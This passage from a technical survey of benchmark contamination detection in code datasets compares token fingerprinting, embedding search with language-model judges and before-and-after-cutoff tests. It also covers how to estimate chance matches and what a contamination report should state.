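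The reference solution keeps a stack of lists that still need processing. It repeatedly takes the last item of the top list. If the item is itself a list, it goes on the stack, and otherwise it goes into the result, which the function reverses at the end. After normalisation, with `next` treated as an ordinary variable, the tokens are:

```
def V ( V ) :
V = [ ]
if not V : return V
V = [ list ( V ) ]
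while V :
V = V . pop ( )
V = V . pop ( )
if V : V . append ( V )
if isinstance ( V , list ) :
if V : V . append ( list ( V ) )
else : V . append ( V )
V . reverse ( )
return V
```

The code in the corpus goes through the list from the front and calls itself on every sublist. Without its first line and docstring, it becomes:

```
V = [ ]
for V in V :
if isinstance ( V , list ) :
V . extend ( V ( V ) )
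else : V . append ( V )
return V
```

The first sequence has 85 tokens and the second has 36. Their longest common run is 12 tokens, `( V ) ) else : V . append ( V )`, so they share no k-gram if k is 13 or more. A smaller k would match only the step that adds an item to a list, which many unrelated programs contain. With the original names, no common run is longer than four tokens. JPlag's newer normalisation would not help either, because it does not turn a stack into recursion.

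### Embedding search with a language model as judge

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, proposed a two-stage search for such pairs. A neural network first turns each benchmark task and each training item into a vector, called an embedding, much as SourceTracker does with code. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

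```
cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. For each task, the search keeps the training items with the highest similarity. A strong language model then compares the task with each of these items to check whether one is a rephrased version of the other.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a similar search on about 260 GB of Olmo 3's data, including 1% of the text for the main training run and all the data for the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions. For each task, they took up to 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of items. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of task and candidate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash accepted.

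A judge was necessary because no similarity threshold separates duplicates from other items. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but even above 0.8 it was only 60% to 85%.

The search found semantic duplicates for 75.9% of 468 Codeforces tasks and for all 257 MBPP tasks. These rates depend on how many candidates the judge checks for each task. When it checked only the closest item, the rates were about 28% and 90%. A search of the whole corpus would probably find duplicates for more of the Codeforces tasks.

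### What the duplicates look like

Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type. The figures are percentages of each benchmark's pairs:

| Relation of the training item to the benchmark task | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Same task, reworded | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
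| Same task in another human language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Complementary task | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general task | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different task, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

The last row is the largest for both benchmarks, so the prevalence figures depend heavily on a broad definition. In the final check, the judge was instructed to accept a training problem that provided "significant algorithmic insight required to solve a major part" of the benchmark problem. This condition is weaker than the study's own definition, which requires that learning to solve one problem be enough to solve the other.

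A semantic duplicate need not contain a correct solution. The match for MBPP's task on the volume of a sphere is a C function that multiplies by `(4/3)`. C drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so this factor is 1 and the function returns the wrong volume. In one Codeforces task, Bob plays a game in which he tries to minimise the number of cakes that Alice eats. The training data restates the game closely, but its solution has Bob maximise that number.

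### What text filters miss

A 13-gram filter removed 6.09% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs. A filter that combined MinHash, CodeBLEU and matching for renamed clones removed 0.21% of the MBPP pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues did not test Dolos or any other winnowing tool. The matching for renamed clones is the closest to winnowing, and its poor result suggests that winnowing would not have done much better. However, the comparison puts any filter that looks at code at a disadvantage, because the judge was instructed in the MBPP prompt to compare the tasks and ignore any solutions, so the code in a confirmed pair could differ.

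*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also describes a search engine that finds inexact matches in corpora of trillions of tokens without comparing whole texts by meaning. The paper lists 36 benchmark items that only the inexact search flagged, with a manual check of each. These items are prose questions on subjects such as electric circuits and genetic diseases. Such a search could catch a reworded task description, but it would probably miss a solution changed from a stack to recursion, because that alters the order of the code as well as the words.

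### Training on duplicates

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They used half of the MBPP tasks (210) and kept the other half for testing. One version of the model trained on the original tasks. Another trained on reworded tasks with new solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and the researchers checked against the benchmark's tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

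| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact duplicates raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen tasks but hardly at all on the unseen ones, the pattern expected from memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on the seen tasks and 7.2 on the unseen ones. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference and could be chance. The model had also been trained on duplicates of every MBPP task before the experiment.

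The model's HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, which fits poorly with the study's main claim. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that semantic duplicates produce "shallow generalization", a gain on unseen items of the same benchmark that does not extend to related benchmarks. The varied solutions may have taught the model to program better, or some of them may have closely resembled HumanEval tasks.

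The claim has better support outside programming. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised its accuracy on both halves from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Its accuracy on a second set of detective puzzles barely changed, but it scored close to chance on those, so an improvement might not have shown.

These experiments used only duplicates, so the researchers also tried a mixture. About 40% of the MBPP candidates they sampled from the top 0.1% were duplicates, which implies four duplicates of each task per 10,000 training items. They added MuSR duplicates to ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, all three models they tested scored 10 to 11 points higher in accuracy on unseen mysteries than they did without the duplicates.

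The share of duplicates in the training data may still be too high for a realistic test. At four distinct duplicates per task in every 10,000 items, duplicates of the 257 MBPP tasks alone would make up about a tenth of the data. The true share is smaller if some items duplicate several tasks, as many probably do. In the MuSR experiment, each duplicate belonged to a single task, and duplicates made up 5% of the data.

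### TRACER

Di and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with four labels. Their system, TRACER, dates from May 2026 and compares descriptions of tasks. The examples are theirs, in shortened form:

| Label | Meaning | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | One solution works for both | Find the largest item in a list | Find the largest number in an array |
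| Nearly identical | Same problem with minor changes | Find the largest item in a list | Find the largest number and its position |
| Shared logic | Different problems, same method | Find the longest string, with a rule for ties | Find the longest string |
| Unrelated | No meaningful overlap | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a graph |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The example of shared logic could also be classed as nearly identical, since the two tasks differ only in the rule for ties.

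TRACER first has a language model rewrite every description in a standard form, then compares the embeddings of the rewritten descriptions. It treats pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 as functionally identical and pairs at 0.6 or below as unrelated. A language model labels the pairs in between. Finally, TRACER discards trivial tasks.

To test it, Di and colleagues paired tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench with items from three fine-tuning datasets. Two of the researchers labelled each pair. Of the 540 pairs in the final test, 29 were functionally identical, 108 nearly identical, 128 shared logic and 275 unrelated. Older methods give only a yes or a no, so for the comparison with them the first three labels all counted as contamination. The main score was F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

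```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Search by Riddell and colleagues, adapted | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Judge from Yang and colleagues, with GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| TRACER, with GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Embedding similarity alone, without a judge, had an F1 of 0.58. The judge therefore accounts for much of TRACER's accuracy.

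Much of its lead over the other methods comes from counting shared logic as contamination. Only 137 of the 265 contaminated pairs are functionally or nearly identical. A detector that flagged exactly those 137 pairs would have a recall of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.68, barely above the adapted search by Riddell and colleagues. The judge from Yang and colleagues is designed to find rephrased versions of a task, so its low recall is expected.

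The test also suits TRACER in other ways. Annotators labeled how two tasks are related and consulted solutions only when necessary, whereas the search by Riddell and colleagues compares programs. Di and colleagues also chose the test pairs from those that TRACER's own embedding model scored above 0.5. The test omits any duplicate that the model scored lower, so TRACER's recall on a full dataset is probably below 0.91.

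### Whether equivalent tasks count as contamination

Yang and colleagues say that rephrased test items should count as contamination. They rewrote HumanEval with different names, coding styles and implementations, and trained two versions of the model CodeLlama on the result. The larger version's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%. Training it on a C translation of the benchmark instead raised its score to 48.2%. The 81.1% score doesn't mean that CodeLlama had become a better programmer than GPT-4, and an n-gram filter would not have flagged the training data. But this training used almost no other data, so the effect may not usually be this large.

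Recent models also seem to do better on familiar tasks than their general ability would predict. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares models' scores on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with their scores on versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. Leading models scored higher on the original tasks, so the paper concludes that they may be overfitted to particular benchmarks.

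On the other hand, one can argue that the purpose of training is to learn standard methods from many examples. MBPP task 412 asks for a function that removes the odd numbers from a list. Any large collection of Python code will contain such a function, and a model that had never seen one would be of little use. Harder cases depend on how much of the solution the training item supplies. Task 125 asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues count as a duplicate a training item about finding the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. To use that item, a model still has to convert task 125 into the largest-sum problem by treating each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1.

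Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give some support to this side. They estimated which training documents influenced two models' answers to simple mathematics questions. A document that influenced the answer to one question tended to have a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same type, and the most influential documents often demonstrated a method in formulas or code. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question. This suggests that, at least for simple mathematics, the models had learned procedures rather than looking up answers.

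The amount of practice may matter as much as the kind. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason to solve the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern, so their correct answers are different evidence about what each model can do.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid the question of what counts as a duplicate by defining contamination by its effect. A model is contaminated if its score on a benchmark is much higher than its score on similar tasks would predict. To allow for differences in difficulty, they fit the prediction to the scores of other models:

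```
excess = actual score − score predicted from the similar tasks
```

In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model's score of 60% on similar tasks predicts 37% on the benchmark, but it scores 72%, 35 points more than predicted. By their definition, a model that has seen thousands of list-flattening functions is not contaminated if it does equally well on new tasks of the same kind. Using rephrased tasks for the comparison tests only whether the model depends on the wording, while using a different benchmark tests whether the skill transfers. Dekoninck and colleagues consider a failure to transfer to another benchmark the least serious kind of contamination, since even small differences between benchmarks can affect scores.

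Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a model can be useful even if it only handles tasks like those in its training data, but say that developers should then disclose this, and that such a model may still fail on unfamiliar problems. That seems right. Even with duplicates in the corpus, a score on MBPP can show that a model writes everyday functions well, but it is not reliable evidence that the model can solve new kinds of problems.

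The broad definition also has a practical drawback. Riddell and colleagues could compare a model's results on matched and unmatched tasks because most tasks had no match. If every MBPP task has a semantic duplicate, there are no unmatched tasks left to compare.

### Costs and errors

Fingerprinting takes a few arithmetic operations per token and runs on ordinary processors. The embedding model in the Olmo 3 search has eight billion parameters, so it needs roughly 16 billion operations per token. Embedding the 260 GB of text took about two days on eight H100 AI processors. Nearly all of that text came from the 1% sample, so embedding the full corpus would take about 200 days on the same processors.

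TRACER sent 13,489 pairs to GPT-5 to judge, which cost $128.60, or about one cent each. Without the embedding step, it would have sent 171,654 pairs, at a cost of $1,635.90. The embedding step passed on only 8% of the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the test set, where about half of the pairs sampled from the same pool counted as contaminated. Di and colleagues sampled equal numbers of pairs from each combination of benchmark and dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

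A low error rate can still produce many false duplicates when a judge sees many candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues had theirs assess 20 unrelated MBPP pairs ten times each, and it called them duplicates 4.5% of the time. If such errors were independent, a task with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99% chance of at least one false duplicate:

```
1 − 0.955^100 = 0.99
```

Errors of this kind do not explain the MBPP result, because a second model checked the positives and real duplicates were common among the candidates. On Codeforces, the judge never accepted an unrelated pair, but it missed 30% of the pairs in which the benchmark task was a special case of the training problem.

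GPT-5 mislabelled 59 pairs in the TRACER test. In half of these cases, it missed the logic that two tasks shared. In another 37%, it confused neighbouring labels. For instance, it labelled keeping only the integers in a list and removing the odd numbers from a list as having shared logic, while the annotators considered them unrelated. Some of its explanations also mentioned features that neither task had. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that language models' judgements of code depend on the model, the format of the task and the wording of the prompt.

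Fingerprints fail in more predictable ways than embedding searches. The same settings always give the same matches, and anyone can inspect the matching passage. An embedding search has no guarantee threshold, and an investigator who finds nothing cannot tell whether the corpus is clean or the network placed a duplicate too far away for the search to find.

Some developers combine the methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items through exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. The check compares only the task descriptions, not the reference answers. Even these small sets form almost five million pairs, and having a judge read them all would cost about $48,000 at TRACER's price.

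## Telling reproduction from independent agreement

Two pieces of code may match without copying if the task leaves little choice in how to write it. Two Python programmers who need the sum of the even numbers in a list will probably both write `sum(x for x in nums if x % 2 == 0)`. They may choose different variable names, but normalisation removes that difference. A large corpus will contain many such lines by people who have never heard of the benchmark.

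The builders of *CIDR* measured how often this happens, although that was not their aim. Their dataset consists of private code from companies. They compared 404,720 files from it with solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, including versions of both benchmarks in languages such as PHP. A shared run of 13 tokens counted as a match, and 907 files had one:

| Benchmark | Matching files |
|---|---|
| MBPP, translated into other languages | 697 |
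| HumanEval, translated into other languages | 153 |
| HumanEval+ (Python, with extra tests) | 31 |
| MBPP+ (Python, with extra tests) | 26 |

Most of the matches came from ten tasks. A common way of splitting a list in PHP alone accounted for 380 files. Few companies are likely to have copied a PHP translation of a Python benchmark into their products, so most of the 907 files are probably chance matches. The CIDR paper reaches the same conclusion, on the grounds that short idioms dominate the list.

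The builders deleted all 907 files anyway. That makes sense when cleaning training data, since it removed only 0.22% of the files, but the same rule would be misleading as a test for contamination. At this rate, a corpus of a billion files would yield more than two million matches even if nobody had copied anything.

### How long a distinctive fragment is

Researchers disagree about how long a match must be to suggest copying. *Agent2World* (2025) treats a shared run of ten tokens as a strong sign of near-copying. It splits text only at spaces, so `range(len(nums)):` is one token, whereas a lexer would count eight. But `x = 0` is three tokens either way, so a ten-token match may still be only a few simple assignments.

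Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, measured the effect of length directly. They collected about 6,000 open-source projects with 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java. For each project, they calculated the share of tokens that lie inside a run of a given length that also occurs in another project. They ignored import statements, identical files and files with the same name, in order to exclude the most obvious copying. The table gives the median share in per cent, first with the original names and then with names replaced consistently:

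| Run length in tokens | C, original | C, replaced | C++, original | C++, replaced | Java, original | Java, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63.3 | 98.3 | 54.5 | 97.9 | 69.5 | 98.2 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 59.5 | 3.2 | 48.1 | 9.6 | 72.2 |
| 35 | 4.1 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 23.0 |
| 77 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 120 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

A line of code averages about seven tokens, so nearly every line has a match elsewhere when names are ignored. At 20 tokens, about three lines, half to three quarters of the code still has a match. Gabel and Su attribute much of the gap between the two columns for each language to coincidence. At 77 tokens and above, the columns are close, and they think the remaining matches are mostly deliberate copying.

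Replacing names therefore turns a fairly distinctive run of 20 tokens into an ordinary one. Tolerating small differences makes it even less distinctive. When Gabel and Su allowed one token in 20 to differ, the Java figure with replaced names rose from 72.2% to 88.1%.

These percentages are probably too low for a modern contamination check. Gabel and Su kept numbers and renamed identifiers consistently within each run, so a normaliser that turns every name into `V` and every number into `N` would produce more matches. Their corpus had roughly three billion tokens, and current training corpora are thousands of times larger.

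GitHub (2021) chose a much longer minimum in *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, an early study of its coding assistant. The study searched for runs of at least 60 words that also occurred in the training data, counting each bracket or punctuation mark as a word and leaving names unchanged. The search flagged 473 of the 453,780 Python suggestions made to nearly 300 employees, and 185 remained after GitHub removed near-repeats.

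Even at this length, GitHub attributed 144 of the 185 matches to repetitive text, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code with "very few natural degrees of freedom", such as a suggestion that used a library in the standard way to read a list from Wikipedia. The other 41 had something specific in common with the training code or its comments. A 60-token match therefore does not prove copying, and a threshold of 60 tokens would exclude most HumanEval solutions, which average 54 tokens.

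### Base rates

Even when any one unrelated function is very unlikely to match a given solution, a large corpus can be almost certain to contain a match. As an invented example, suppose that each unrelated function has a probability p = 10^−7 of matching, and that the corpus has N = 10^8 functions.

```
expected chance matches       = N × p = 10^8 × 10^−7 = 10
probability of at least one   = 1 − e^(−10) > 99.99%
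```

The search would almost certainly find a match whether or not anyone had copied the solution, so finding one provides practically no evidence.

Independent agreement quickly becomes less likely as solutions get longer. Another part of the CIDR study, in which a small language model predicted unseen company code, gives a rough idea of the rate. The model's perplexity for Python was 2.24, which means that it gave each actual token a probability of about 1/2.24, or 45%, on a geometric average. On that basis, each additional token roughly halves the chance that another programmer would have written the same code. The model's tokens are word fragments and include names, so each additional normalised token would reduce the chance by less.

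The next table assumes that a solution of 20 tokens has ten expected chance matches and that each further token halves this number. It also assumes that one solution in ten really has a copy in the corpus, and that the search finds 90% of the copies. The last column then follows from Bayes' rule:

```
m0 = 1 − e^(−Np)             chance of a match if there is no copy
m1 = 1 − 0.1 × e^(−Np)       chance of a match if there is a copy
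P(copy | match) = 0.1 × m1 / (0.1 × m1 + 0.9 × m0)
```

| Solution length in tokens | Expected chance matches | Chance of a match without a copy | Probability that a match means a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 25 | 0.31 | 27% | 28% |
| 30 | 0.0098 | 1.0% | 91% |
| 35 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 99.7% |

Searching for the 20-token solution gives the investigator no new information. A match on a 30-token solution is persuasive by itself, but in a benchmark with 164 solutions of that length, one or two would still match by chance.

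The rarity of the shared code matters as much as its length. Suppose a solution and a function share three fingerprints. If each fingerprint occurs independently in one function in 100, the chance that an unrelated function has all three is 10^−6. The expected number of such functions in a corpus of 10^8 is then 100. If each fingerprint occurs in one function in 10,000, the expected number is 0.0001.

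Fingerprints from the same idiom are not independent, so multiplying their frequencies makes a match look rarer than it is. Counting the functions in the corpus that contain all the matched fingerprints is safer. A combination can be rare even if its parts are not. *On the Lexical Distinguishability of Source Code* (2015) looks for small sets of words and symbols, not necessarily unusual on their own, that identify a piece of code.

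Code that appears in two places tends to be common elsewhere too. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017) compared 290.7 million blocks of code on GitHub with 2 million from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. When it compared hashes of the blocks' tokens, only 9,044 distinct blocks appeared on both sites. But these accounted for 3.8 million of the GitHub blocks, an average of about 420 copies each, compared with eight for all distinct GitHub blocks.

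Duplication also means that matches are not independent. Ten matching files may all contain code copied from one function, which would make them a single coincidence. An investigator should count only distinct matches when estimating how likely they are to have arisen by chance, and record the number of copies separately, because code that is repeated often is more likely to be memorised. All 41 quotations that GitHub identified came from code in at least ten files, and 35 came from code in more than 100.

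### Similarity to a single reference

In *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human code from model code. The classifiers did worse on repositories from after the models' training cutoff, possibly because the models had memorised some of the older code. The researchers could easily have compared each model's function with the human version written for the same description, but they decided against using similarity to test for memorisation.

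They argue that the result would have meant little, because many of the functions have only a few idiomatic forms. A model that had never seen a standard sorting wrapper could still write it almost word for word. Functions would also score higher than classes, but without knowing the training data, nobody could tell whether this was because the models had memorised more functions or because functions are shorter and simpler.

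*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It runs a model on the same bug several times in separate sessions and computes a contamination score. Half the weight goes to how close the model's answers are to the reference patch. Another fifth goes to how little that closeness varies between sessions, on the theory that a model gives the same memorised answer every time. But if a bug has one natural fix, a competent model will find it in every session even if it hasn't memorised it, and both parts of the score will rise.

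Rahman and colleagues are right about similarity on its own, but their objection is weaker when the match includes details that the task does not require, such as a misspelled variable name or an arbitrary constant.

Low similarity is ambiguous too. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compared successful patches with the reference patches by their added lines and by their raw text, and concluded that the agents were not reproducing the references verbatim. That conclusion is fair, but neither measure would recognise a copy with renamed identifiers. The researchers also searched the agents' actions for attempts to look up the solution online, which is useful because an agent with internet access can copy an answer that its model never memorised.

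### ReproBAIT's 25-token check

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild biological AI tools from a paper or just its abstract, without general internet access. The code for two of the tools is public, so the agents' models might have memorised it. The researchers measured what share of each agent's code fell within exact matches of at least 25 tokens with the original. They also used a language model to check the transcripts for signs of information the agent had not been given.

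The results for ProteinMPNN, a protein design tool released in 2022, were as follows. Each overlap figure is an average over up to three runs:

| Agent | Material supplied | Code in exact matches | Runs with signs of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Abstract | 6.3% | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full paper | 1.6% | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Abstract | 0.0% | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full paper | 0.2% | 2 of 3 |
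| Kimi K3 | Abstract | 0.1% | 2 of 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Full paper | 2.7% | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Abstract | 0.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Full paper | 0.2% | 3 of 3 |

For RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool from 2025, the average overlap was never above 0.3%.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues call this moderate evidence consistent with memorisation of ProteinMPNN. They caution that the overlap score is not conclusive, since an agent can draw on memorised code without repeating it. For example, five of Qwen's six runs showed signs of recall, but almost none of its code matched. They also caution that neither test establishes how much memory contributed to the agents' success.

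The study does not measure how much overlap to expect by chance, for example by comparing the original with an independent human version. The RFdiffusion3 figures are a partial substitute, and they suggest that agents rarely match 25 tokens of another program just by following common conventions. Gabel and Su found that 4% to 10% of Java code with its original names matched at 20 to 35 tokens, but they looked for matches across hundreds of projects. An overlap of 6.3% with a single project is hard to explain unless Claude remembered some of the code, particularly as it had only the abstract.

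### Independent solutions as a baseline

The most direct way to measure convention is to compare programs that people wrote separately for the same problem. Contest archives hold many such programs that are known to be correct. An investigator can fingerprint each one with the settings used for the model's output and calculate its similarity to the reference solution.

Suppose that an archive has 500 independent solutions, and that four of them are at least as close to the reference as the model's program is. If the model's program were just another independent solution, the probability of it ranking so high would be

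```
(4 + 1) / (500 + 1) = 1.0%
```

This is reasonable evidence for one problem chosen in advance. In a test of 100 problems, one such result would be expected by chance.

The baseline has to come from the same problem because normal similarity varies so much between problems. In Dickey's course, two students' solutions to a graph problem scored about 60% even though they approached it differently. Both contained Tarjan's algorithm, which the course allowed them to take from a textbook. The assistant who reviewed the matches said the right cutoff depended on the problem's difficulty. *MLE-bench* uses the same figure, 60% on Dolos, as its threshold for human review in every contest.

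Even programs for different tasks can look alike. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) ran Dolos on 126 games written by OpenAI's model o1. The median game had a similarity of 0.41 to its closest match, much of it from the standard code that connects a game to the test software. The median for plagiarised programs in Dolos's own example sets was 0.72.

Contest archives are an imperfect baseline because some entrants copy, and people who submit after the contest may have read the official solution. Both make independent solutions look more alike than they are, which can hide real memorisation. Using only submissions made during the contest and removing known copies reduces the problem. HumanEval has no such archive, so someone would have to commission independent solutions.

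Rahman and colleagues expect models to favour the most common patterns in their training data, so a model's program may be closer than most human programs to any conventional solution, including the reference. The investigator can test for this by comparing the model's program with the other 500 solutions. If it is unusually close to all of them, it is probably just conventional, but if it is close only to the reference, memorisation is more likely. If the model instead memorised a contestant's program, that program should stand out as the nearest match.

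Comparing against a model that has not trained on the item, as Meeus and colleagues did, also controls for convention, but any other difference between the two models' training can distort the result. The Yale study's control model had this weakness because its training data contained similar code for some tasks.

### Before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a solution written after its training data ended. If it does better on older tasks than on newer ones, contamination may be the reason. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* was the first thorough study to make this comparison, and later researchers have refined the method.

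The main difficulty is that newer tasks may simply be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) deals with this by adding control models. It uses LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding dated contest problems, and compares each tested model with others whose cutoffs are later than all the problems:

```
gap    = success rate before the cutoff − success rate after it
excess = gap of the tested model − gap of the control models
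```

If a tested model falls from 60% to 45% and the controls fall from 80% to 72%, the excess is 15 − 8 = 7 points. For GPT-4o, the study has about 207 problems in the 160 days before the cutoff and 194 in the 160 days after it, so the model's own fall has a standard error of up to five points, and a small amount of contamination would be hard to detect. The controls may also have trained on solutions to all the problems, and solutions to older problems have had longer to spread online. Some of the fall in the controls' scores may therefore come from contamination, and subtracting it would understate the tested model's contamination.

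*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares programming languages instead. In Java, GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, it solved 35.8% and 21.6%. Its scores stayed level in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the later tasks were just harder, all four scores might be expected to fall, but the OCaml and Haskell scores started low and had less room to fall.

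Comparing similarity as well as success gives stronger evidence. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on operating system kernel crashes fixed before and after January 2025. The model did better on the older crashes, with an advantage of 6.85% in resolving them and 22.73% in producing patches almost the same as the developers' own. As the number of attempts rose from one to ten, the advantage in resolving crashes shrank from 8.72% to 3.69%, while the advantage in matching the developers' patches grew from 20.28% to 25.73%.

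We would expect this pattern if the model remembered some of the developers' fixes. Convention should make patches resemble the originals in both periods, so it can't easily explain the difference. It could still explain it if the older bugs happened to have more obvious fixes, which a baseline of independent repairs could reveal.

Before-and-after comparisons are becoming harder on the newest models. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Anthropic's current models have a cutoff of June 2026, which leaves only a few months of newer tasks. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the paper's sources. A single cutoff date can also be misleading, as with Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose main training data ends in September 2025 but whose data for later stages runs to May 2026.

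Older benchmarks may have no tasks from after a model's training cutoff. Most SWE-bench patches date from before 2023, while nearly all leading models have cutoffs in 2024 or later. *BenchChecker* (2026) therefore tries to identify the tasks that a model has probably seen and recalculates its score without them. Closed models did significantly worse on the remaining tasks. If the method tends to select tasks with short, conventional fixes, some of that drop would come from removing easy tasks.

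Another option is to change the tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a DeepSWE comparison in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original 89 tasks to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered versions may be harder, so the comparison also needs a model that has seen neither set, or human programmers who attempt both.

### A reporting standard

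Readers can judge a match only if they know how the investigator found it and how often similar matches occur by chance. A report on fingerprint evidence should therefore give at least the following details. The example is an invented comparison of a model's programs with 150 reference solutions:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Comments and layout removed, variable names replaced with `V` and numbers with `N`, built-in function names kept |
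| k and w | k = 25 and w = 16 in lexer tokens, so the guarantee threshold is 40 |
| Threshold | At least 60% of the solution's fingerprints and no fewer than three, fixed before the test |
| Chance baseline | 2 of 400 independent human solutions passed the threshold, so 0.75 matches expected in 150 tasks |
| Result | 12 matches |
| Inspected examples | All 12 printed in full, 7 of them with unusual names or comments in common |

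Existing studies report some of this information. MLE-bench names its tool, its k of 23 and its threshold, and plots the highest similarity for each winning submission. ReproBAIT gives the minimum run length and the overlap for each agent. GitHub published the matching passages, so readers who disagree with its categories can reclassify the passages themselves. The CIDR builders keep a log of every deleted file and the task it matched, but only licensees can see it. Studies most often omit the chance baseline, and without it readers can't tell whether 12 matches are strong evidence or about what chance would produce.

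If there are too many matches to print, the investigator should inspect a random sample and not just the most striking cases. If a tenth of the matches were real copies, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one, so a sample with none suggests that real copies are rare. People will not always agree on what counts as a copy, so the report should also state how many cases were uncertain. GitHub's reviewers were unsure about 34 cases.

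The report should also list the tasks that were too short to test, because counting them as clean would make the benchmark look less contaminated than the evidence supports.
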